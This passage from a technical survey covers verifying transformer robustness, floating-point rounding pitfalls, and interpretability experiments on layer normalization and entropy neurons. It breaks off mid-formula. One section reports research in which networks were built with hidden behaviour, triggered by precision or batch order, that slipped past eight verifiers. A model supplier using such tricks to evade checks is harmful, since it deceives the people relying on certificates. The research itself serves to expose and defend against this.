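and a similar argument gives an upper bound. If x and y both lie between 1 and 3, the bounds are x + y − 1 and 3x + y − 3. At x = y = 2, they give 3 and 5, on either side of the true product of 4. The verifier treats softmax as a series of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication, and bounds each of them in turn.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on transformers with up to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could shift the vector of one word by a limited distance. For a one-layer model of Yelp reviews, the average certified radius was 0.483, compared with 0.00031 for a simpler method that tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each neuron.

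### Layer normalization without the division

For the transformers in these tests, Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation σ from standard layer normalization but kept the subtraction of the mean. The division makes linear bounds very loose because the verifier needs a lower limit on σ, and σ depends on the squares of the entries' deviations from their mean. If a deviation could be either positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero.

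Suppose a vector has 100 entries, half of them 0.1 above the mean and half 0.1 below, so that the standard deviation σ is 0.1. An attacker who can move the vector by a Euclidean distance of 0.2 can push any single entry past the mean, but not many at once, so σ can't fall below 0.08. The linear bounds treat each entry separately and allow all 100 deviations to be zero together. Only the small constant added to the variance inside the square root then prevents division by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁵, the verifier has to allow for division by 0.003, which makes its output bounds about 25 times too large.

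An appendix compares one-layer models with standard normalization, altered normalization and no normalization. The figures are averages, and the last column gives the distance to the nearest replacement word that changes the prediction.

| Dataset | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.384 |
| Yelp | No division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 |
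| Yelp | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.905 |
| SST (film reviews) | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.630 |
| SST (film reviews) | No division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST (film reviews) | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.628 |

On Yelp, removing the division raised the certified radius 25-fold, but the radii of the two models are not on the same scale. A standard transformer of this kind normalizes the word vectors right after looking them up, so making them all ten times longer would hardly affect its output but would make every distance in the table ten times larger. This may partly explain why the nearest successful attack is so much further away in the standard model. A fairer comparison is the certified radius as a share of the distance to that attack, which was about 0.13% for the standard model and 48% for the altered one.

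Shi and colleagues trained each version from scratch, so the certificate for the altered model is valid for that model. A developer who deploys the altered model loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on Yelp and gets a much more informative guarantee. It would be a mistake to quote 0.483 for the standard model, whose true radius lies between 0.019 and about 15.4. That radius may well be larger than 0.483, but the proof for the altered model is no evidence of this.

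Even without the division, the bounds loosened with depth. With three layers, the average certified radius on Yelp fell to 0.072, or 7% of the distance to the nearest attack. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT because they considered them too difficult to verify tightly. Later experiments on trained language models address whether such models can do without the division.

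### Sparsemax in place of softmax

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, adopted the normalization without division and replaced softmax as well. They wanted to find the exact size of the smallest change that alters a prediction, so they wrote the entire network as constraints for an optimization program. The program could handle linear pieces and products of variables, but not exponentials. Sparsemax avoids exponentials by computing each attention weight as

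sparsemax(s)ⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. For the scores 1 and 0.5, τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Softmax would give 0.62 and 0.38.

The networks predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane, based on one second of driving data. One-layer transformers with both alterations identified the direction of departure with 98.31% accuracy, compared with 98.01% for those with softmax and standard normalization. The altered network can therefore perform the task, but these accuracies don't show that the two are equally robust. Liao and colleagues verified robustness only for the altered transformer and for MLPs of similar size.

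Sparsemax could make a network more or less robust. If the first score rises from 1 to 1.5, the first position's weight rises from 0.75 to 1 under sparsemax but only from 0.62 to 0.73 under softmax, so sparsemax is more sensitive to the change. But once sparsemax gives a position zero weight, lowering its score further has no effect and changes to its value don't affect the head's output, whereas under softmax every position always has some influence.

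This uncertainty affects the answer to the question in the paper's title. Liao and colleagues trained five transformers and five MLPs and checked each on 20 inputs, allowing changes of up to 0.01. The MLPs were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. They presented this as a counterexample to earlier tests on images, in which transformers had generally been more robust. The driving task may explain the difference, but so may sparsemax or the missing division. Verifying the softmax version would help to separate these explanations, but the exact method can't verify softmax. Liao and colleagues described their approach as "merely an interim solution".

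The networks were also small, with about 1,600 neurons. Some inputs still took more than an hour to verify, even though only the last time step was open to attack.

### Tighter bounds on attention

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) still used normalization without the division, but it improved the bounds on the products inside attention. In the earlier example, where x and y lie between 1 and 3, the lower bound x + y − 1 on xy is exact whenever x or y is 1, but at x = y = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. Starting from the opposite corner gives another valid lower bound, 3x + 3y − 9, which is exact at x = y = 3 but gives −3 instead of 1 at x = y = 1.

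Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound:

xy ≥ (1 − α)(x + y − 1) + α(3x + 3y − 9), for any α between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues derived this from the ReLU relaxation, where α is the slope of the lower line. Setting every α to zero recovers the older method. Their best version adjusts the α of each product by gradient descent until the prediction is certified or time runs out. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can weaken the certificate but cannot make it false.

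With one layer, the new method certified about the same radius as the older one, or slightly more. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large. The extra precision increased the average time per problem from 11 seconds to 16 minutes for six-layer models of film reviews.

All these models, from one layer to six, omit the division, so the larger radii apply to the altered architecture. The new bounds concern only products, so they could also be used on a standard transformer, but the bound on the division would still be loose. Liu and colleagues also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT, but they do not state whether their version keeps the division, so it is unclear which architecture those certificates cover.

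For text models, the inputs are also a problem. The certificates cover every point within some distance of a word's vector, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few of those points may correspond to meaningful words. A guarantee against tiny shifts in a vector may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who swaps one word for another.

### Circuits checked by a solver

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, altered a language model much more heavily to verify one of its circuits. Somani used a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. To prove a property, a researcher gives the solver the circuit's equations and the claim that the property fails for some input in a stated set. If no values satisfy all of these formulas, the property holds for every input in that set.

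The circuit's task was to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double. Somani began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and replaced layer normalization with BandNorm, a function made of linear pieces. One version passed all the checks. For a retrained version, the solver could not determine whether the decisions on half of the 128 inputs were robust, even to very small changes, because a change might cross from one linear piece to another. None of these changes altered a decision. A retrained model without any normalization passed at every size of change tested.

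Removing the final normalization also makes robustness easy to calculate. The scores are then linear in the final residual stream vector. If the correct mark leads the other by m, the decision survives any change to each entry of that vector smaller than

m / ‖u₁ − u₂‖₁,

where u₁ and u₂ are the rows of the final matrix that score the two marks, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. With a lead of 2 and a sum of 100, each entry can change by up to 0.02.

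Somani then moved to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with sparsemax instead of softmax and a piecewise-linear function in the MLP layers. Further training allowed Somani to remove all 25 normalization steps, which raised the model's loss on its standard test text by 0.0087. The total increase over an ordinary GPT-2 baseline was 0.0716. Somani also replaced the QK circuit of an attention head with a fixed program that uses the tokens and their positions to determine where the head attends. To restore exact behaviour, Somani retrained only the parts of the program heads that determine what they copy.

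The verified circuit consists of the token vectors, the first MLP layer and this one head. For all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list, the solver confirmed that the circuit picks the correct mark and that no change of up to 0.01 per entry in the final residual stream vector alters the choice. The smallest certified radius was 0.015. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

Somani states that the proof covers this rebuilt circuit, not the original model. Earlier attempts to find an exact circuit without rebuilding the head had narrowly failed. For example, a circuit selected on 768 prompts gave the wrong mark on one of 512 new prompts.

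Even the rebuilt model may not depend on the verified circuit. Before installing any programs, Somani removed this head and another from the model without normalization, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Other components can evidently make the correct choice on most prompts without these heads, and the certificate does not describe those components. The full rebuilt model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly in testing, but the circuit's proven robustness does not extend to the full model.

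The proof also treats the circuit's numbers as exact fractions, while the running model rounds them. In Somani's tests, the scores from the two versions differed by at most about 0.00000001. Given the certified radii, a difference this small is very unlikely to change a decision on the listed prompts, at least on the system Somani tested.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so they can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The exact sum of 2²⁴ and 1, 16,777,217, falls between two available numbers and rounds back to 16,777,216. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits.

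The result also depends on the order of addition, as in the earlier example with 2⁵³. In a deployed network, even the number of inputs the hardware processes at once can change that order.

In an ordinary network, most of these differences are small. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, estimated how much rounding error arises in each layer's attention and normalization steps and how much later layers amplify it. On GPT-2, the estimates correlated positively with the measured error in all 18 runs. In runs where Baek stabilized the riskiest layers, the final hidden state differed from a more precise reference by about 0.1%, and by at most 0.3%. Baek's formula leaves out constants that depend on the hardware, so it can show where errors are likely to arise but cannot certify a limit on them.

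The division in layer normalization also causes problems here. In Baek's formula, its contribution is roughly proportional to the length of the vector divided by the spread of its entries. For example, the vector (100.01, 100.03) should normalize to (−1, 1), but a computer that keeps only four significant digits rounds both entries to 100.0 and loses the difference between them.

### Certificates that rounding falsified

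Small rounding errors can still make a certificate false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to give exact answers for image classifiers. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, where the correct class's worst-case lead is about as small as the rounding error. They then searched nearby and found images that the network misclassified when run, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each needed its own search.

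Rounding errors in both the network and the verifier's optimization software contribute to such failures. Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against a malicious user.

For an honestly trained network, these failures occur where the lead is almost zero. As with the infinite-width certificates, a verifier could allow for rounding error by requiring a lead larger than a proven limit on that error. This remedy is much weaker when an attacker supplies the network, because the attacker can choose weights that make the effect of rounding large. Jia and Rinard built such networks and used them to mislead CROWN, a verifier based on linear bound propagation. The threat is realistic if an organization uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

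### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers already accounted for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues argue that this is a different problem from accounting for rounding in the deployed network. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software. When the order of addition varies between runs, a single input can have several outputs, and practical soundness requires the bounds to contain all of them.

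Their propositions concern the simplest case, a sum of known numbers. If the verifier adds the numbers in some order, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up at each step, the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the computer's result if the computer uses the same precision and order.

If the computer adds numbers in a different order from the verifier, the verifier's interval can miss the computer's result. A verifier that calculates (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ in single precision does not round, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds 1 twice rounds away each 1 and gets 16,777,216. Szász and colleagues proved that such cases exist under every standard rounding mode. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because it also gives 16,777,218.

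A verifier could cover every order of addition by finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules for finding these orders don't work. For example, adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest result. With 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2²⁴ + 6 because each step rounds up, while adding the small numbers first gives 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard in general.

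More sophisticated verifiers have the same weakness. For a sum of known numbers, linear bound propagation reduces to the interval calculation above. Another family of methods produces slightly wider intervals, but Szász and colleagues proved that these intervals can also miss possible results.

### Eight verifiers against hidden behaviour

To test this, Szász and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.11% and added hidden components that make it behave normally under one precision or order of addition and give wrong answers under another. In the version that depends on precision, accuracy was 98.11% at one setting and 0.11% at the other. In one version that depends on order, accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

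They then ran eight verifiers on these networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images. A practically sound verifier should not have certified any of them.

All eight verifiers missed the behaviour that depends on precision. They all detected the easiest of the three networks that respond to order, and none detected the hardest. On the intermediate one, MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed, while DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono succeeded. Szász and colleagues regard these successes as luck, because the theory does not guarantee that the four would succeed again on a similar network.

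The failure on the hardest network is less alarming than the others, because Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size, and none triggered the network's hidden behaviour. They argue, however, that it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex system might use, so a verifier should account for all possible orders.

The experiment shows that a certificate from any of these verifiers is poor protection against a malicious supplier. It does not measure how often certificates fail for networks that nobody has tampered with, because the networks tested were deliberately constructed. Szász and colleagues also cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who produced misclassifications just by changing the order of operations.

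### Ways to make the certificate match the computer

If the deployed system always uses the same precision, rounding mode and order of addition, a verifier can follow them exactly. Its bounds are then practically sound, by the first proposition above. Szász and colleagues consider such assumptions unavoidable, because covering every environment would take too much computation. But the certificate would apply only to that configuration, and a new software library or a different batch size could invalidate it.

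A looser approach would avoid the search for the worst order. According to a textbook result, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

whatever the order, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1, 1 and 2²⁴, this allows an error of about 2, which is just enough to cover the result that the interval missed. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, it allows about 0.006. A verifier that widened every sum by this amount would be using a sound relaxation of the order of addition. These allowances would build up from layer to layer, so the certified radii would shrink, and the verifier would still need to know the precision. Szász and colleagues did not test a verifier of this kind, and they leave the design of practically sound verifiers to future work.

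Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers stay within range. Jia and Rinard suggest verifying quantized networks, which use low-precision integers, and Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. A network that stores its weights as integers but adds in floating point still depends on the order of addition. Quantization also changes the weights, so the verifier has to analyse the quantized network rather than the original.

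## Experiments on freezing or removing layer normalization

The division in layer normalization loosens a verifier's bounds and complicates interpretability research. Interpretability researchers often freeze the divisor at its value from a single run. A network with three coordinates and two output tokens shows what this can miss.

Suppose the final residual stream vector is (2, 0, 0) and normalization rescales every vector to length 4, which gives (4, 0, 0). The output matrix uses only the first two coordinates, so the logits are 4 and 0, and softmax gives the first token a probability of 0.98. Now a neuron adds (0, 0, 3.46). If the scale is frozen, normalization still multiplies by 2, so only the third coordinate changes and the logits stay at 4 and 0. If the scale is recomputed, normalization doesn't change the new vector, (2, 0, 3.46), because its length is already 4. The logits become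 2 and 0, and the first token's probability drops to 0.88.

Someone who freezes the scale can therefore prove that this neuron has no effect on the output. The proof is correct for the frozen network, but in the real network the neuron raises the second token's probability from about 2% to 12%. A sound relaxation would give a weaker result that holds for both networks. If the neuron can add anything from 0 to 3.46, normalization multiplies by a number between 1 and 2, so the first logit lies between 2 and 4.

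### Entropy neurons

Trained language models contain neurons much like this one. Researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer with large output weights but hardly any direct influence on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably did something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that they work through the final normalization step. They are called *entropy neurons* (or confidence neurons) because they change the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In the example above, entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.37.

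To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues took the vector w that each neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active, multiplied it by the final matrix W_U, and calculated how much the result varies across the vocabulary:

LogitVar(w) = Var(W_U w / (‖W_U‖ ‖w‖)).

The division removes the influence of the lengths of w and of each token's row in W_U. A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a low LogitVar suggests little direct effect. Entropy neurons have a low LogitVar and a long w.

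In their main experiment, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with the normalization denominator free to change and once with it fixed. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens of web text. The two measurements did not differ significantly for the random neurons. They differed a great deal for the entropy neurons, and in some cases fixing the denominator removed most of the effect. Fixing the denominator is thus a good approximation for most neurons in that layer but a very poor one for a few.

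The counterpart of the toy network's third coordinate in GPT-2 Small is harder to spot. W_U maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so it could respond to every direction in the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by how strongly W_U responds to them and found almost no response to roughly the last dozen. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this *effective null space*, lengthening the residual stream vector without directly changing the logits.

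The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by the size of the vector, so an analysis that freezes the scale misses the same effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found an effective null space of 96 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B. It also reports that disabling entropy neurons changed whether a model relied on its prompt or on what it had learned in training, and did so more often than disabling random neurons.

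Average effects understate what these neurons do on particular inputs. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of text and then repeated them, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they capped this neuron's activation at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. An analysis that freezes the normalization scale would attribute almost none of that drop to the neuron.

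Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first half, which suggests that those heads help to trigger it. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which uses entropy neurons to estimate how uncertain a model is when it answers from retrieved documents, notes that the evidence for this link comes from exact repetition and short repeated phrases. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training, and concluded that they cannot explain the change in confidence. However, it compared the neurons' weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still activate differently.

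### The error in direct logit attribution

*Direct logit attribution* is a common way to measure how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to a prediction. It takes the vector c that the component added to the residual stream, divides it by the recorded normalization scale and multiplies it by W_U. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared it with the component's direct effect, which they define as

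DE(c) = LN(r) W_U − LN(r − c) W_U,

where r is the final residual stream vector and LN is the real normalization step. Neither quantity includes the component's influence on later layers. The only difference between them is whether normalization responds when c disappears. For the neuron in the toy network, direct logit attribution gives 0 for the first logit, while the direct effect is 2 − 4 = −2.

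Baroni and colleagues calculated both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

Part of this error may come from the choice of comparison. The direct effect removes a component's output entirely. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that setting a head's output to zero can change the scale far more than replacing it with an average or with the head's output on other text. The frozen scale would probably look more accurate if the output were replaced in one of those ways instead.

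An analyst can easily calculate a component's exact direct effect by subtracting the component and normalizing again. Freezing the scale remains popular because the resulting attributions sum to the logit. In the toy network with the neuron active, the first logit is 2. Direct logit attribution assigns 2 to the original vector and 0 to the neuron, whereas the exact direct effects are 2 and −2, which sum to 0. Direct logit attribution is the right method for dividing a logit among components, but finding out what happens when a component is missing requires the exact direct effect.

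### When the scale responds to a missing head

Rushing and Nanda came to the same problem from experiments that disable attention heads. When they disabled a head, the logit of the correct token often fell by less than the head's direct contribution, a phenomenon called *self-repair*. They had expected later layers to do nearly all the repairing, but some of it came from normalization. If nothing except the final normalization follows the head, the change in the logit is

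Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where S and S′ are the normalization scales before and after, and ΔDE is the change in the head's contribution at the old scale. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so S′ is smaller than S and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. A frozen scale predicts a fall of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit actually falls by only 0.21, because a 2% increase in everything else makes up for more than half of the loss.

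Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. They limited each value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise figure.

They also suggest freezing normalization while disabling heads, because disabling a head can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the resulting change in the normalization scale may be an artefact of the experiment. This reasoning makes sense for studying what a head normally contributes. It doesn't apply to entropy neurons, which change the scale as part of their normal function, or to claims about how a network would behave with the head actually removed.

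Freezing the normalization scale makes little difference in some experiments. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled the heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the intact model, the right name led the wrong one by about 4.6 logits. With ten heads disabled, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of this lead. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. That leaves about 0.14 for normalization, and its share never exceeded 0.21 however many heads were disabled.

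Measuring the lead rather than the full logit helps explain why the change is so small. Normalization multiplies all logits by the same factor, so the lead changes in proportion to its own size. With a ratio of 1.02, a lead of 4.6 changes by 0.09 and a logit of 15 by 0.3.

Freezing layer normalization can even improve results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup heads, which contribute more once other heads are disabled. The known backup heads in GPT-2 Small kept 81% of their extra contribution when every normalization denominator was fixed at its value in the intact network. Fixing the denominators also raised the method's chance of ranking a backup head above an ordinary one from 94.1% to 98.3%.

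### Fine-tuning a model to work without normalization

Baroni and colleagues wanted models for which the frozen-scale calculation is exact. They replaced the standard deviation σ in each normalization step with a constant, the average σ at the moment of replacement. This makes the step linear, so its constants can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

Doing this to every normalization step at once damaged the model beyond repair, probably partly because σ varies so much between positions. The vector at the first token of a text is often nearly ten times as long as the others, so a constant suited to the rest of the text leaves it far too large. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. They counted the normalization before attention as two steps, one for the QK circuit and one for the values, which makes 37 replacements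 in GPT-2 Small. They made these replacements between training steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step fine-tuning run, with an extra penalty that encouraged σ to be similar at every position.

The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset used for fine-tuning, the loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than for control models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept normalization. An increase of 0.067 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6.5%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

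Direct logit attribution has 0% error in the altered models, because replacing σ with a constant leaves nothing nonlinear between the residual stream and the logits. But the attributions describe the altered models, not the originals. In the control version of GPT-2 Small, which kept normalization, the error was 58%.

The altered models also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalization its length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution when using the altered models as substitutes for the originals.

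Somani used the same general approach to remove layer normalization from a sparsemax model, with 5,000 further training steps. Merging the constants into neighbouring weights should leave the output unchanged, but rounding in low-precision arithmetic at first made the merged and unmerged versions differ considerably. When Somani merged the weights in double precision and compared the outputs in single precision, the largest difference in any logit was about 0.00007.

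### Three sequences with enormous losses

From these results, Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The average losses support a narrower claim, that a GPT-2 model can learn to predict most text almost as well without it. A component can be important in one network even if fine-tuning can produce another that works without it. The original models depended on normalization, since they broke when it was removed all at once.

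The altered GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a more varied collection of text that includes computer code. Its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and the ranges containing 99.9% of the losses were also similar. According to an appendix, the difference in means came from three sequences out of 10,000 (about 10 million tokens in total). To raise the mean to 130, those three must have had an average loss of roughly 400,000 per token, whereas guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

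The three sequences included a legal document and computer code. The trouble began around tokens such as tabs and page breaks, in combinations not found in OpenWebText. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens missing from OpenWebText, the altered model's mean loss was 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original.

Real normalization rules out losses of this size because it fixes the length of the final vector, up to learned constants, which caps every logit for every possible input. A constant scale sets no such cap. If the toy network's vector were (2000, 0, 0), real normalization would still give logits of 4 and 0, and the loss on the second token would be about 4. With the multiplier frozen at 2, the logits would be 4,000 and 0, and the loss would be 4,000. Removing normalization therefore removes a cap that is useful for worst-case guarantees, even if the average loss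 hardly changes.

A different recipe avoided the failure on the same data. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, blended every chosen normalization step gradually into a fixed linear one, all at the same time. They also penalised the final vectors for straying from a single target size. One version kept the final normalization step and another removed them all. The mean losses on The Pile were:

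| Model | Control with normalization | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the last removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.85 | 2.89 | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.47 | 130.22 | 2.53 | 2.65 |

Removing normalization therefore does not have to cause the enormous losses. But the fully altered models' logits are still unbounded, and a good average on one dataset cannot rule out other inputs that trigger the same problem. Kanavalau and colleagues leave open whether the models are robust to extreme activations and unfamiliar text. They also trained small models from scratch, starting with ordinary normalization and gradually removing the internal steps during training, but only up to 30 million parameters. Both removal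 studies used GPT-2, a model family from 2019, so they provide little evidence about removal from current models.

### Overconfidence after removal

Entropy neurons should stop working once the normalization scale is constant, and an experiment on GPT-2 Medium found that they do. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading entropy neurons in the original and altered versions of the model. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%, but it changed neither in the altered model. Fine-tuning had left the neurons' weights looking much the same, so this is good evidence that they act through normalization.

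The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more confident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, roughly the difference between spreading probability evenly over 17 tokens and over 13. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019 with a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020, so the 0.0019 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error rose by a factor of 1.8 rather than 18.

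Disabled entropy neurons explain only part of this. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three entropy neurons in the control model, and its entropy then matched the altered model's. The losses still differed by about 0.06, so the altered model had other problems. Fine-tuning also seems to affect confidence by itself. In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 without normalization and 2.358 in the control, so the model fine-tuned with normalization was the most confident.

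Kanavalau and colleagues proved a result that points to another possible cause. With the final normalization in place, lengthening the last residual stream vector h has no effect on the output, so training gains nothing from it. Without that step, the gradient of the loss ℓ satisfies

∇ℓ · h ≤ −(1 − p) m,

whenever the correct token has a probability p and leads every other token by a margin m > 0. The right-hand side is negative, so a small training step lengthens the vector. In the toy network, doubling logits of 4 and 0 lowers the loss on the first token from 0.018 to 0.0003 without changing which token comes first. Training can thus reduce the loss on tokens the model already gets right by making it more confident.

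When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization from the small models they trained, logits grew rapidly. The penalty on vector size largely prevented this growth. The penalty in the earlier GPT-2 experiments pushed vectors toward similar sizes but did not hold them to a fixed size. The lack of a fixed size may have contributed to GPT-2 Medium's overconfidence, though neither set of experiments tested this directly.

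### Attribution patching without normalization

Normalization was also the main suspected cause of errors in *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one that produces the right answer and a corrupted one that usually does not. Researchers run the network on the corrupted prompt, replace one internal activation a with its value from the clean prompt, and measure the change in some output f, typically a difference between two logits. A large change suggests that the activation carries information the task needs. Activation patching requires a separate run for every activation.

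Attribution patching estimates all these changes from two forward passes and one backward pass, by linearizing the network around the corrupted prompt:

change in f ≈ ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted).

Normalization can make attribution patching's estimate badly wrong. Suppose the corrupted activation is (2, 0, 0), the clean one is (−2, 0, 0), and normalization rescales both to length 4. Patching in the clean activation changes the first logit from 4 to −4. But stretching or shrinking (2, 0, 0) slightly has no effect after normalization, so the gradient in that direction is zero and attribution patching predicts no change.

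Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing normalization makes attribution patching a more accurate estimate of activation patching. They applied both methods to the original GPT-2 Small, a control version and a version without normalization, using 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. The estimates were about equally wrong in all three models. Removing normalization increased the total error, averaged over layers, by only 0.026 on a scale of normalized logit differences. The standard deviation between layers was 0.082, so this is effectively no change.

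The result comes from one task and one small model, and fine-tuning could have introduced new errors that cancelled an improvement. The simpler explanation is that most of the error comes from the network's other nonlinear parts, including the MLP activation functions and the attention softmax.

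## Experiments on explanations with fixed attention patterns

Interpretability researchers also freeze attention patterns. At position i, an attention head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the residual stream, where xⱼ is the vector at position j. With the weights Aᵢⱼ frozen, this sum is linear, so everything that earlier layers wrote into xⱼ has its own separate effect on the result.

This was enough for the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues. Ordinary language models also have MLP layers, which stay nonlinear when attention is fixed.

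### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built an interpretable *replacement model* that imitates a network's internal activations. It replaces the MLP layers with millions of *features*. Each feature reads one direction of the residual stream at one layer, stays at zero unless the reading exceeds a threshold, and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Few features are active at any token (88 on average in the largest version for an 18-layer research model), and people can often label a feature from the texts that activate it.

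With attention running normally, this replacement model chose the same next token as the 18-layer original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made it fairly hard. To get closer to the original on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the replacement's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators. The output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but the construction guarantees this, so the match isn't evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

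An *attribution graph* shows how the active features affect each other and the output in this frozen network. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

aₛ · w(s→t),

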